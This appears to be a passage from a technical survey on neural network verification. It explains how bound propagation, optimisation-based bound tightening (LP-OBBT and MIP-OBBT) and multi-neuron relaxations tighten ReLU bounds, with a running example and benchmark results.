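Salman and colleagues tested how much the barrier matters in practice by using linear programs to compute the best bounds in the class for every neuron and for the output. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust.

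| Training | Change per pixel | Attack succeeds | MIP, one-hour limit | Best linear program | Slopes set by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the second row, the MIP solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the images where even the best linear program failed. Replacing fixed slopes with the best linear program gained only about 10 percentage points. The barrier hardly matters in the third row, because that network was trained with a bound from the same class.

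In mixed-integer verification, the barrier limits how tight the coefficients l and u can be, but it doesn't limit the final answer, because the binary variables can remove the remaining error. However, the looser coefficients leave some unnecessary binary variables in the model, such as the one for b, where u = 0.5.

Methods outside the class can give tighter bounds, including semidefinite relaxations, exact solvers, searches that split neurons into cases, and joint relaxations of several neurons. A relaxation of a single neuron can also do so if it uses the neuron's individual inputs rather than just their weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the tightest relaxation of this kind over a box. In the running example, it includes the inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so b ≤ −0.5, which is the exact bound.

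The full description can need exponentially many inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a fast way to find the one that a given point violates most. On their test networks, a propagation method using these inequalities verified more images than the best linear program over triangles.

### When α-CROWN equals the linear program

α-CROWN cannot pass the barrier, but it can reach it. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) state that, when fully converged, it gives the same bounds as LP-OBBT, which solves linear programs over the big-M relaxation for each neuron. That is correct only under some conditions.

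For a single bound, with l and u fixed for all earlier neurons, the best slopes give the same value as the linear program. Salman and colleagues show that the slopes then correspond to variables of the linear program's dual. If the two methods use different intermediate bounds, either can give the tighter result. In an example from Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN started with a much looser bound than a linear program built on CROWN's initial bounds, but soon reached a tighter one because it improved the intermediate bounds along with the output bound, while the linear program kept them fixed. When they rebuilt the linear program with the improved bounds, its result was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

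This does not breach the barrier. LP-OBBT recomputes each layer's bounds before moving to the next, and tighter bounds in one layer can only shrink the triangles that later layers build on. LP-OBBT is therefore always at least as tight as α-CROWN. α-CROWN matches it throughout the network only if it finds the best slopes separately for the lower and upper bounds of every neuron.

Gradient steps do not guarantee the best combination of slopes. In a deep network, the bound contains products of slopes from different layers, so the search can settle on a worse combination. Programs also usually stop after a set number of steps.

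Most programs tune all slopes to tighten the bounds on the network's output, which suits a verifier that only needs the output's sign. These slopes may not give the tightest bounds on hidden neurons. A MIP uses the bounds of every neuron as coefficients, so it would benefit from slopes tuned separately for each neuron, though this takes more computation.

The equality also fails once a search has split neurons into active and inactive cases. The linear program then includes the condition a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0 for each split neuron, whereas back-substitution only replaces the ReLU with the matching straight line. Extensions such as β-CROWN also account for this condition.

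### Implementations and why they run on GPUs

The most widely used implementation is auto_LiRPA, a Python library. It represents a network as a graph of elementary operations and needs only a pair of linear bounds for each type of operation. Li and colleagues list ReLU, sine, multiplication, division and softmax among those it supports. Where paths through the graph meet, as in networks with skip connections, it adds the coefficients from all paths before going further back. The library computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the verifiers that took the top two places in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2024 and 2025.

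*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a new C++ implementation of bound propagation. Luna first runs interval arithmetic to find the unstable neurons and then makes backward passes only where they can help. The first layer needs none, for example, because its interval bounds are already exact. For α-CROWN, Luna keeps separate slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts, and for lower and upper bounds. It also stores the tightest intermediate bounds found so far, so tuning the slopes for the output cannot loosen them.

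LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition, using 20 optimisation steps for each program. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems within five minutes and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Their output bounds were nearly the same, and the largest difference in average width was about 10%, in Luna's favour. On a GPU, both programs finished every problem, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times faster. Part of that lead comes from start-up time, which was 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. Both programs round numbers as they calculate, so their bounds are valid only up to rounding error.

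GPUs suit the method because back-substitution is almost entirely matrix multiplication, which they are built for. One backward pass can handle all the neurons in a layer, with a row of the coefficient matrix for each neuron, and many separate problems can run in parallel. According to Li and colleagues, a GPU can process tens of thousands of smaller input regions at once. Linear programming solvers are much harder to parallelise in this way, which is why Salman and colleagues needed a cluster.

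Xu and colleagues compared the speed of linear programming and α-CROWN inside a branch-and-bound search on CIFAR-10 problems. On the easiest set, a verifier that solved linear programs took 523 seconds and 585 branches on average, or about 0.9 seconds per branch. With α-CROWN on a GPU and the same basic rule for choosing neurons to split, the search went through 2,589 branches but took 12 seconds, or less than 0.005 seconds per branch.

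Small networks gain nothing from a GPU. On the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 weights, Luna took 1.4 seconds per problem on CPUs and 3.9 seconds on a GPU. For the much larger CIFAR-100 image classifiers, the GPU cut the average time from 45 seconds to 13, even though the GPU average included the largest networks. The CPU average left those networks out because auto_LiRPA had timed out on them without a GPU.

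## Solve an optimisation problem for each neuron

Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) builds a model of the network for each neuron and uses a solver to find the largest and smallest values that the neuron's pre-activation can take in that model. These are the upper bound u and the lower bound l. OBBT takes far more computation than linear bound propagation, but the solver finds the tightest bounds that the model allows. The model can also keep its binary variables, in which case OBBT is not limited by the convex relaxation barrier.

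### The two problems for one neuron

In the running example, the upper bound of b is the solution of this problem:

maximise h1 + h2 − 2.5

subject to

a1 = x1 + x2,  a2 = x1 − x2,  with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1],

and, for i = 1 and 2,

hi ≥ 0,  hi ≥ ai,  hi ≤ ai + 2(1 − zi),  hi ≤ 2zi,  zi ∈ {0, 1}.

Minimising the same expression gives the lower bound. The constraints are the big-M encoding of the first layer, and the 2s in them come from the bounds −2 and 2 on a1 and a2. A neuron's problem therefore needs valid bounds on all earlier neurons.

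Grimstad and Andersson, in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, describe a single forward pass that starts from valid bounds for every neuron and goes through the layers from input to output. At each neuron it solves the two problems and writes the new bounds into the model before moving on, so later neurons get tighter big-M coefficients. If the new bounds prove a neuron stable, all later problems no longer include its binary variable.

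### LP-OBBT and MIP-OBBT

LP-OBBT lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns both problems into linear programs. For b, it gives the upper bound u = 0.5, attained at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5 and z1 = z2 = 0.75. Linear bound propagation gave the same upper bound, as expected from the barrier. The lower bound is −2.5, which is exact, and computing it doesn't require choosing a slope.

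MIP-OBBT keeps the binary variables, so the solver has to respect four cases:

| Active neurons in the first layer | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 | 2 |
| only the first | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| only the second | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The sum never exceeds 2, so b is at most −0.5, which is its exact maximum. Because this maximum is negative, the neuron is always inactive. The main problem then needs two binary variables instead of three, and the sample property, 0.6 − ReLU(b) > 0, follows without any search.

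Preparing the main mixed-integer program this way requires solving many others, but these become nearly as hard as the main problem only towards the last layers. The problems for early neurons are small, and those for later neurons benefit from the tight coefficients already found.

How much looser LP-OBBT's bounds are than MIP bounds depends on the network. Badilla and colleagues trained 96 digit classifiers and computed both, allowing up to an hour for each bound. In the last layer, the LP and MIP bounds were mostly very similar. The worst case was in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, where the LP bound was twice the MIP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, so the close agreement may not extend to deeper networks. These networks were also easy cases, because training penalised large weights and pruning removed small ones.

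Grimstad and Andersson found a larger difference in two networks that predict the pressure in oil pipelines, each with 100 hidden neurons. On average, they proved 4% of the neurons always inactive with interval arithmetic, 7% with LP-OBBT and 16% with MIP-OBBT. The computing times were 0.09, 0.55 and 8.9 seconds, respectively.

### How the work grows with depth

OBBT solves two problems per neuron, so it solves 2,000 for a network with ten layers of 100 neurons. If the input set is a box, it can skip the first layer because the interval bounds there are already exact, which leaves 1,800.

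The number of problems grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the problems get larger in deeper layers. With n neurons per layer, the model for a neuron in layer k contains up to (k − 1)n binary variables. In this example, the model for a neuron in the tenth layer contains up to 900 binary variables, which allows up to 2^900 cases.

Linear programs avoid this explosion, but solving them still takes much longer as networks grow. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues timed LP-OBBT on digit classifiers. Going from six layers to nine raised the average time per image from 50 to 386 seconds with 100 neurons per layer, and from 218 to 2,825 seconds with 200. The nine-layer networks have only about 1.5 times as many neurons, so most of the increase came from each program taking longer to solve.

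Lastrucci and colleagues note that OBBT usually relaxes the binary variables and even then scales badly to deep and large networks. The fastest verifiers avoid OBBT. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), all the top tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound.

### Five procedures

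Letting binary variables take fractional values or leaving out layers reduces the computation needed to solve a subproblem. Grimstad and Andersson combine these two simplifications into five procedures. They abbreviate relaxing the ReLUs as RR, removing layers as LR, and doing both as LRR.

| Procedure | Layers in the model | Binary variables | Type of problem | Can use limits on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
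| LRR | the previous layer only | none | interval arithmetic | no |
| RR | all | all relaxed | LP | yes |
| LR | those before the neuron | all kept | MIP | no |
| SEMI-RR | all | kept before the neuron, relaxed from its layer onwards | MIP | yes |
| NO-R | all | all kept | MIP | yes |

RR is LP-OBBT and LR is MIP-OBBT as described above. LRR needs no solver, because maximising a weighted sum over a box gives the interval formulas.

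Adding constraints to a model can't increase its maximum, so most of the procedures can be ranked by tightness. NO-R is at least as tight as SEMI-RR, which is at least as tight as both RR and LR. RR and LR are both at least as tight as LRR, but neither is always at least as tight as the other, because LR models the earlier layers exactly but leaves out the later ones, while RR includes every layer but only approximately.

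If nothing restricts the output, the later layers have no effect on the exact bounds, since the network produces an output for every input. LR, SEMI-RR and NO-R then give the same bounds, and LR needs the least computation of the three. In the running example all three give u = −0.5, compared with 0.5 for RR and 1.5 for LRR. The ordering assumes that the solver finishes every subproblem.

### Tightening backwards from the output

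Only counterexamples matter in verification, so a verifier can limit the output by adding the condition that the property fails. The bounds then need to hold only for inputs that satisfy this condition. Surrogate models often have output limits too, set by the larger problem that contains them.

Suppose the property to check in the running example is that b stays below −1. A counterexample must have b ≥ −1, so h1 + h2 must be at least 1.5. Without this condition, a1 ranges from −2 to 2. The condition raises its lower bound by an amount that depends on the method:

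- Interval arithmetic gains nothing. Since h2 can be as large as 2, it concludes only that h1 ≥ −0.5, which is true of any ReLU output.
- LP-OBBT gives a1 ≥ −1.5. In the relaxation b is at most x1 − 0.5, so x1 must be at least −0.5, and x2 is at least −1.
- MIP-OBBT gives a1 ≥ −0.5, the exact value. If the first neuron is inactive, then h2 = x1 − x2 must be at least 1.5. Adding 2·x2 to both sides gives a1 ≥ 1.5 + 2·x2, which is at least −0.5.

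Grimstad and Andersson explain why propagating intervals backwards tightens bounds so little. A new limit on a weighted sum tightens the range of one term only if it cuts off more than the combined width of all the other terms. Here the interval for b has width 4, of which h2 accounts for 2, so the condition b ≥ −1, which cuts off 1.5, tightens neither h2 nor any other term. If n terms have equal widths, the limit must remove more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of the sum's interval, which is 99% for 100 terms. In the forward direction, any tightening of a term with a nonzero weight tightens the sum.

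They conclude that neurons should be processed mainly from input to output. One such pass is enough, and the order within a layer probably matters little. A second pass of RR or SEMI-RR can still help, because the model then includes the tighter bounds that the first pass found for later layers.

To measure the backward effect, they generated ten random networks with three inputs, hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons, and one output. They first limited the output to [−1, 1], which had no effect on the earlier neurons, and then narrowed the range step by step until only the value 0 remained. The table shows the mean width of the bounds for the widest and narrowest output ranges.

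| Procedure | Output in [−1, 1] | Output fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LRR | 3.656 | 3.656 |
| RR | 1.942 | 1.914 |
| LR | 1.257 | 1.257 |
| SEMI-RR | 1.257 | 1.240 |
| NO-R | 1.257 | 0.951 |

Only NO-R benefited much from the output limit, and its mean width fell by 24% only under the most extreme limit possible. SEMI-RR barely improved although it keeps the binary variables of the earlier layers, so relaxing the later layers seems to lose most of the information. NO-R also became slower as the output range narrowed, while the run times of the other procedures stayed about the same. The networks were small and untrained, so the percentages may not carry over to trained ones.

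### Output constraints without a solver

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), Kotha, Brix and colleagues added output constraints to linear bound propagation. Their method, INVPROP, attaches a multiplier γ to each constraint and needs no LP solver.

The example above shows how it works. Every counterexample satisfies −1 − b ≤ 0. Adding γ(−1 − b) to a1 can therefore only lower it, for any γ ≥ 0:

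a1 ≥ a1 + γ(−1 − b).

Back-substitution gave b ≤ x1 − 0.5. Inserting this and a1 = x1 + x2 gives

a1 ≥ (1 − γ)x1 + x2 − 0.5γ.

With γ = 0, the smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is −2, the ordinary bound. With γ = 1, x1 cancels and the smallest value is −1.5, the same bound as LP-OBBT. Increasing γ beyond 1 makes the bound worse.

INVPROP uses gradient steps to optimise the multipliers γ together with the slopes α of the lower lines. Any nonnegative γ gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. Setting every γ to 0 reduces the method to α-CROWN.

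The bounds of a layer now depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so one forward pass is no longer enough. INVPROP goes through the layers from last to first and repeats this while the bounds improve. In a control problem that Kotha and colleagues studied, repeating the pass reduced the total width of the bounds in one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude. The computation needed to refine every layer this way grows with the square of the depth, so they suggest using output constraints only in layers close to the output.

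In a test on four digit classifiers with 50 images each, adding INVPROP to the verifier α,β-CROWN raised the number of images proved robust from 149 to 154. DeepSRGR, an earlier method that handles output constraints with an LP solver, had proved 133. It took between 781 and 8,960 seconds per image on average, while α,β-CROWN with INVPROP took less than 9.

The gain was clearer on an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of 116 problems that α,β-CROWN could not settle without tightening the intermediate bounds, it verified 48 within five minutes each. With output constraints in the last two intermediate layers, it verified 54 and solved almost all of them faster.

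Bounds of this kind hold only for possible counterexamples to one property, so a different property requires new bounds. If a neuron's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, no input can satisfy the output condition, which is enough to prove the property.

### Cheap bounds first

Grimstad and Andersson start every OBBT procedure from interval bounds, which take almost no time to compute. *FOMTools* (2026), a software package that verifies optimisation algorithms, keeps the tightest bound found so far for each variable.

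Many neurons never need the expensive method, because tightening the bounds of a stable neuron further does not improve the encoding. Tjeng and colleagues use this in a staged procedure that they call progressive bounds tightening. It takes a list of methods, ordered from cheap to expensive, and does the following for each neuron:

1. Compute an upper bound with the current method and keep it if it is the smallest so far. If it is 0 or less, stop.
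2. Compute a lower bound and keep it if it is the largest so far. If it is 0 or more, stop.
3. If the sign is still open, move to the next method on the list.

For b, the procedure tries interval arithmetic, LP-OBBT and MIP-OBBT in that order. Interval arithmetic gives [−2.5, 1.5] and LP-OBBT gives [−2.5, 0.5]. Both intervals contain zero, so the procedure continues to MIP-OBBT, which gives an upper bound of −0.5. This bound is negative, so the procedure stops without solving the last minimisation.

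The same idea applies to a layer that outputs the largest of several values. If one value's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the first value can never be the largest, so the procedure stops refining its bounds.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much time this saves in the experiment where they also replaced l and u with −M and M. The list contained only interval arithmetic and LP-OBBT. The times are averages per image, in seconds.

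| Version | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Cases explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 |
| LP-OBBT from the start, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 |
| Bounds computed for all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 |

Starting with interval arithmetic cut the total time by more than half and left the search the same size, so the bounds were no looser. Computing the bounds took 98% of the full verifier's running time. They were tight enough for the solver to finish without branching on more than 95% of the images.

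The version in the last row computed bounds that allow every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1, rather than bounds for the neighbourhood of one image. The verifier could then reuse them for every image, after an initial computation of 3,593 seconds that is not included in the table. But the search took about 700 times as long, because the bounds were much looser than they needed to be for any single image.

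The list can also include methods that need an intermediate amount of computation. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding Fast-Lin and similar methods between interval arithmetic and LP-OBBT, which could settle more neurons before the first linear program is solved. Another intermediate option is to model only a few of the layers before the neuron.

### Stopping the solver early

A MIP solver can be stopped early and still provide a valid bound. While maximising, it tracks the value of the best solution found so far and the dual bound, which is a value that no solution can exceed. The dual bound comes from the relaxations of the cases still open. It falls as the search continues and is valid at every moment. Tjeng and colleagues point this out in response to an earlier paper that had denied it.

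For b, the dual bound starts at 0.5, the LP value. Suppose the solver first splits on z1. With z1 = 0, the relaxed maximum is −0.5. With z1 = 1, it is still 0.5, because the relaxation allows h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 at x1 = x2 = 1. The dual bound is the larger of the two, so it stays at 0.5. It falls to −0.5 only after the solver also splits on z2. If a time limit ended the search after the first split, the solver would return the same bound as LP-OBBT.

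The best solution found so far is not a valid upper bound. If the solver had tried only x1 = x2 = 0, its best value would be −2.5, and using that as u would exclude most real inputs from the model.

The solver can also stop before the time limit once the sign of the maximum is known. If the dual bound falls to 0 or below, the neuron is inactive. If the solver finds a solution with a positive value, no valid bound can prove the neuron inactive, but continuing may still be worthwhile because a smaller u improves the relaxation.

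When a solver stops without a usable dual bound, for example because of numerical problems, Badilla and colleagues use the norm bound from the previous layer.

Time limits can make the computation much faster while widening the bounds only slightly. In a pair of deeper pipeline networks, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, NO-R took 5,080 seconds on average and gave a mean width of 0.662. With a limit of 60 seconds per subproblem, it took 1,771 seconds and gave a mean width of 0.678, compared with 13.4 for interval arithmetic.

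A very short time limit can reverse the ordering of the procedures. Grimstad and Andersson allowed one second per subproblem for networks with six inputs and hidden layers of 80, 40 and 40 neurons, which they had trained to approximate quadratic functions.

| Procedure | Time | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| LRR | 0.3 s | 48.18 |
| RR | 6.0 s | 13.41 |
| LR | 196 s | 7.14 |
| SEMI-RR | 335 s | 9.59 |
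| NO-R | 473 s | 8.49 |

Without a time limit, NO-R and SEMI-RR could not have been looser than LR, but with one second per problem, the solver made more progress on LR's smaller problems. RR removed most of the excess width in six seconds, while LR needed more than 30 times as long to reduce the remaining width by about half. Whether the tighter bounds justify the extra time depends on the problem they are used for. In Grimstad and Andersson's optimisation tests, they did so mainly for the larger networks.

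### Running neurons in parallel

In the forward pass, a neuron's problem depends on the bounds of earlier layers but not on those of other neurons in its own layer. Different processors can therefore solve a layer's problems at the same time, as they did in the experiments by Badilla and colleagues. With enough processors, a layer takes as long as its slowest problem.

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) limited each linear program to five seconds and used interval bounds when the solver did not finish. If all the programs for a layer ran in parallel, computing the bounds would take at most about five seconds per layer, whatever the width of the network. They note that branch and bound, by contrast, is hard to parallelise and may gain little from it. On a machine with many processors, this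 is a reason to spend more of the total effort on computing bounds before the search.

### Stronger descriptions of a single neuron

LP-OBBT can also give tighter bounds if the linear program uses the stronger description of a neuron from the previous section, which takes the range of every input into account. For h1, that description replaces the upper line h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 with two inequalities:

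h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The old inequality is the average of the two new ones, so it allows every point that satisfies both and some points that violate one of them. For h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the corresponding inequalities are h2 ≤ 1 + x1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Because a neuron can have so many of these inequalities, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add them only as needed. Their method, OptC2V, solves the ordinary linear program, finds the inequality that the solution violates most at each earlier neuron, adds these to the program and solves it again. It does this three times for each bound.

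In the running example, one round is enough. The LP solution for the upper bound of b violates h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, the two inequalities that give the exact bound of −0.5. Adding them to the LP proves the neuron inactive without binary variables.

Results are usually worse in deeper layers. The inequalities treat each neuron's inputs as a box, which is correct for x1 and x2 but not for the outputs of a hidden layer. They also depend on the bounds of those outputs, so loose bounds in one layer still loosen the bounds in the next.

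Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared OptC2V with ordinary LP-OBBT on seven image classifiers. In total, OptC2V proved 3,547 images robust, up from 2,433 with LP-OBBT. An attack failed on 5,533 images, so no method could have verified more than that. OptC2V took between 1.2 and 2.8 times as long as LP-OBBT on six of the networks, and about four times as long on the seventh, a large convolutional network. The relative increase in time was smallest on the network where LP-OBBT was slowest, which had nine layers of 200 neurons. The average time there rose from 2,825 to 3,451 seconds.

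Extra variables can replace the inequalities, as in the extended formulation that Anderson and colleagues describe in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. Each neuron has its own copy of every input, and the constraints treat its active and inactive cases separately. This relaxation is exactly as tight as the full set of inequalities, but a layer of 200 neurons that receives 200 inputs needs 40,000 additional variables in every linear program.

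Tsay and colleagues reduce this number by splitting a neuron's inputs into N groups and adding one variable for each group's share of the weighted sum. The formulation is equivalent to big-M with a single group and as tight as the extended formulation with one group per input. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation strictly tighter. Two groups per neuron would add 400 variables to the layer of 200 neurons.

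Each group also needs bounds on its partial sum. Tsay and colleagues compute these and the bounds on the complete sum with linear programs, so each neuron needs 2N + 2 programs instead of two. The group bounds can be tighter than those from a box because they account for some of the dependence between inputs. For example, if h1 and h2 belong to the same group, the linear program limits their sum to 3, while their separate ranges allow 4.

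Grouping inputs with similar weights worked best, while randomly chosen groups did worse than plain big-M when both used OBBT bounds.

Across eight sets of verification problems on digits and colour photographs, big-M solved 451 problems, the formulation with two groups solved 552 and the one with four solved 470. Every run used OBBT and had a limit of one hour per problem. Four groups gave a tighter relaxation than two, but not by enough to make up for the larger linear programs at every step of the search. On the hardest set of photographs, the problems that all three formulations solved took an average of 744 seconds with big-M, 176 with two groups and 1,041 with four.

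## Use relations between pairs of neurons

Linear programs over triangles relax each ReLU separately, which loses much precision. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), the perturbations that LP-OBBT can prove harmless are usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those a complete verifier can. A joint relaxation of two or more neurons in the same layer can pass the convex relaxation barrier without binary variables, so the bounds still come from linear programs.

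### What separate triangles lose

In the running example, a1 and a2 each range from −2 to 2, but they cannot both be large at the same input. Since a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2,

|a1| + |a2| = 2 · max(|x1|, |x2|) ≤ 2.

The point (a1, a2) therefore lies in a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The diamond has half the area of the square that the two intervals form.

The identity ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2, applied to both neurons, gives

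h1 + h2 = (a1 + a2)/2 + (|a1| + |a2|)/2.

On the square, |a1| and |a2| can both be 2, so the last term can be as large as 2:

h1 + h2 ≤ (a1 + a2)/2 + 2.

This is the sum of the two upper lines, h1 ≤ a1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ a2/2 + 1. On the diamond, the absolute values add up to at most 2, so the last term is at most 1:

h1 + h2 ≤ (a1 + a2)/2 + 1.

Since a1 + a2 = 2·x1 is at most 2, the first inequality gives b ≤ 0.5 and the second gives b ≤ −0.5, which is the exact bound.

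LP-OBBT's linear program already restricts a1 and a2 to the diamond |a1| + |a2| ≤ 2, because it contains their equations and the limits on x1 and x2. The solution that gives the bound of 0.5 has a1 = a2 = 1, a point on the diamond's edge that actual inputs can reach. The error is in the outputs, h1 = h2 = 1.5, which the program allows because each triangle uses only the interval of its own neuron.

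Each point on a neuron's upper line is a weighted average of the line's two ends. To get h1 = 1.5 at a1 = 1, we have to give a1 = 2 a weight of 3/4 and a1 = −2 a weight of 1/4. On the diamond, a2 is 0 at both ends, so its average is also 0, and no average of points that can occur has h1 = 1.5 and a1 = a2 = 1. A joint relaxation excludes this combination because it starts from the convex hull of both neurons' values, the smallest convex region that contains every combination of a1, a2, h1 and h2 that can occur.

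The joint inequality appears in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019), whose worked example has the same first layer. In that example, the next neuron receives h1 + 2·h2. Separate triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 5 on its input, while the joint relaxation gives the exact bound, 4.

The previous section also reached b ≤ −0.5, using four inequalities that involve a neuron's individual inputs, such as h1 ≤ 1 + x2. The joint inequality implies all four. Combined with h2 ≥ 0 it gives h1 ≤ 1 + x1, combined with h2 ≥ a2 it gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and the two for h2 follow in the same way. It is also stronger, because at x1 = x2 = 0 the four inequalities allow h1 = h2 = 1, while the joint one limits the sum to 1. Joint inequalities are not always stronger, however. The inequalities that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe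 can tighten the relaxation even in a layer with a single neuron, where there are no pairs.

### One extra linear program per pair

To get past the convex relaxation barrier, Rössig and Petkovic (2020) add inequalities for pairs of neurons, a technique they call OBBT2. It reuses solutions that LP-OBBT has already computed. For two unstable neurons in the same layer, it works as follows:

1. Take the LP solution that maximises a1, read off its values of a1 and a2, and replace negative values with 0. Call the result (p1, p2). The solution that maximises a2 gives (q1, q2) in the same way.
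2. Set c1 = q2 − p2 and c2 = p1 − q1. Neither can be negative.
3. Solve one new linear program, which maximises c1·a1 + c2·a2 over the current relaxation. Call its value γ, and let δ = c1·p1 + c2·p2.
4. Add the constraint c1·h1 + c2·h2 ≤ max(γ, δ) to the relaxation.

In the running example, a1 is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where a2 = 0, so the first point is (2, 0). The second is (0, 2). Both coefficients are therefore 2, and δ is 4. The new linear program maximises 2·a1 + 2·a2 = 4·x1, so γ is also 4. The added constraint is 2·h1 + 2·h2 ≤ 4, which gives b ≤ −0.5.

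The constraint holds in all four combinations of states. If both neurons are active, their outputs equal their pre-activations, and the left side is at most γ. If only the first is active, h1 is at most p1 and h2 is 0, so the left side is at most c1·p1, which is at most δ. The same bound holds if only the second is active, because the line c1·h1 + c2·h2 = δ passes through both points. If neither is active, the left side is 0. When the region extends beyond that line, γ is larger than δ and the constraint moves outwards, parallel to the line.

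The constraint is weaker than the full joint relaxation because it contains the outputs but not the pre-activations. Suppose the first layer had a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + 1), which is always active, and a later neuron received h1 + h2 − h3. The true maximum of this input is 0, which follows from the joint inequality h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 because h3 = x1 + 1. OBBT2 gives an upper bound of 1, the same as separate triangles. When x1 is 0 or less, the triangles already limit h1 + h2 to x1 + 2, so a constant limit of 2 adds nothing there.

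Rössig and Petkovic tested the method in a solver based on SCIP, an academic MIP solver. They compared bounds on 23 problems in which the property holds. Some involved two-layer digit classifiers, and others involved ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers. OBBT2 gave tighter bounds than LP-OBBT, but they call the improvement quite minor. MIP-OBBT gave the tightest bounds.

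The pair constraints could reduce the number of cases in the search, but even the best configuration with OBBT2 had a higher mean running time than the baseline without it. On the digit problems, the configuration with the lowest mean time used only standard MIP techniques. It ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem, a difference that Rössig and Petkovic attribute to network depth.

They also compared their solver with others, but without using OBBT2. On ACAS Xu it was clearly faster than the branch-and-bound program of Bunel and colleagues, but slower than ReluVal, which uses bounds that take less computation and branches much more. On the larger digit classifiers, with 512 neurons per layer, it again did considerably better than Bunel and colleagues' program. These results support combining bound tightening with a MIP solver, but they are not evidence for using pairs.

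### How fast the number of pairs grows

A layer with n unstable neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 neurons that is 4,950 pairs, so OBBT2 would solve 4,950 linear programs in addition to the 200 that LP-OBBT solves to bound the individual neurons. For 512 neurons it would solve 130,816 in addition to 1,024. There are even more groups of three, with 161,700 in a layer of 100.

Stable neurons do not count, so if cheaper bounds prove half of the 100 neurons stable, only 1,225 pairs remain.

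Using every pair still took too much computation, so Rössig and Petkovic designed a rule for selecting the pairs most likely to strengthen the relaxation. The rule did no better than taking the neurons in a fixed order.

### Groups of two to five neurons

Singh and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth by putting each neuron into exactly one group, so that 100 neurons form 50 pairs. Their verifier, kPoly, starts from the bounds that DeepPoly computes. For each group of k neurons it then does three things:

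1. It bounds every sum of the group's pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This takes 3^k − 1 bounds, which is 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three. In the running example, the eight bounds describe the diamond exactly.
2. It splits this region into 2^k parts, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the parts together and adds the resulting inequalities to the linear program.

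The third step can take time exponential in k, so kPoly computes the exact hull only for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, it computes the hulls of all ten subsets of three neurons and combines their inequalities.

The effect accumulates over many layers. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box formed by the bounds on the ten outputs. The volume was 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. Per output, the intervals became about five times narrower with pairs and eight times narrower with groups of three.

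The table shows how many images DeepPoly and kPoly proved robust on four of the nine networks tested.

| Network | Correctly classified images | DeepPoly | kPoly | kPoly's mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 960 | 160 | 441 | 307 s |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 950 | 259 | 506 | 464 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | 980 | 158 | 347 | 477 s |
| Colour photographs, 107,496 neurons | 290 | 243 | 245 | 91 s |

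DeepPoly took at most 12 seconds per image on these networks. The small gain in the last row fits a pattern in the results, where kPoly added less on robustly trained networks.

Grouping contributes less than the first two rows suggest, because on fully connected networks kPoly also tightened the neurons' bounds with linear programs and used the exact MIP encoding for part of the network. A cleaner test compared the same linear program with and without groups on the first 100 images for the small convolutional network. It verified 20 images with separate triangles, taking nine seconds per image on average, and 35 with groups.

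kPoly groups the neurons whose triangles have the largest areas, since these have the most error to remove. When Singh and colleagues formed the groups at random instead, the bounds were worse, but kPoly still verified 34 images.

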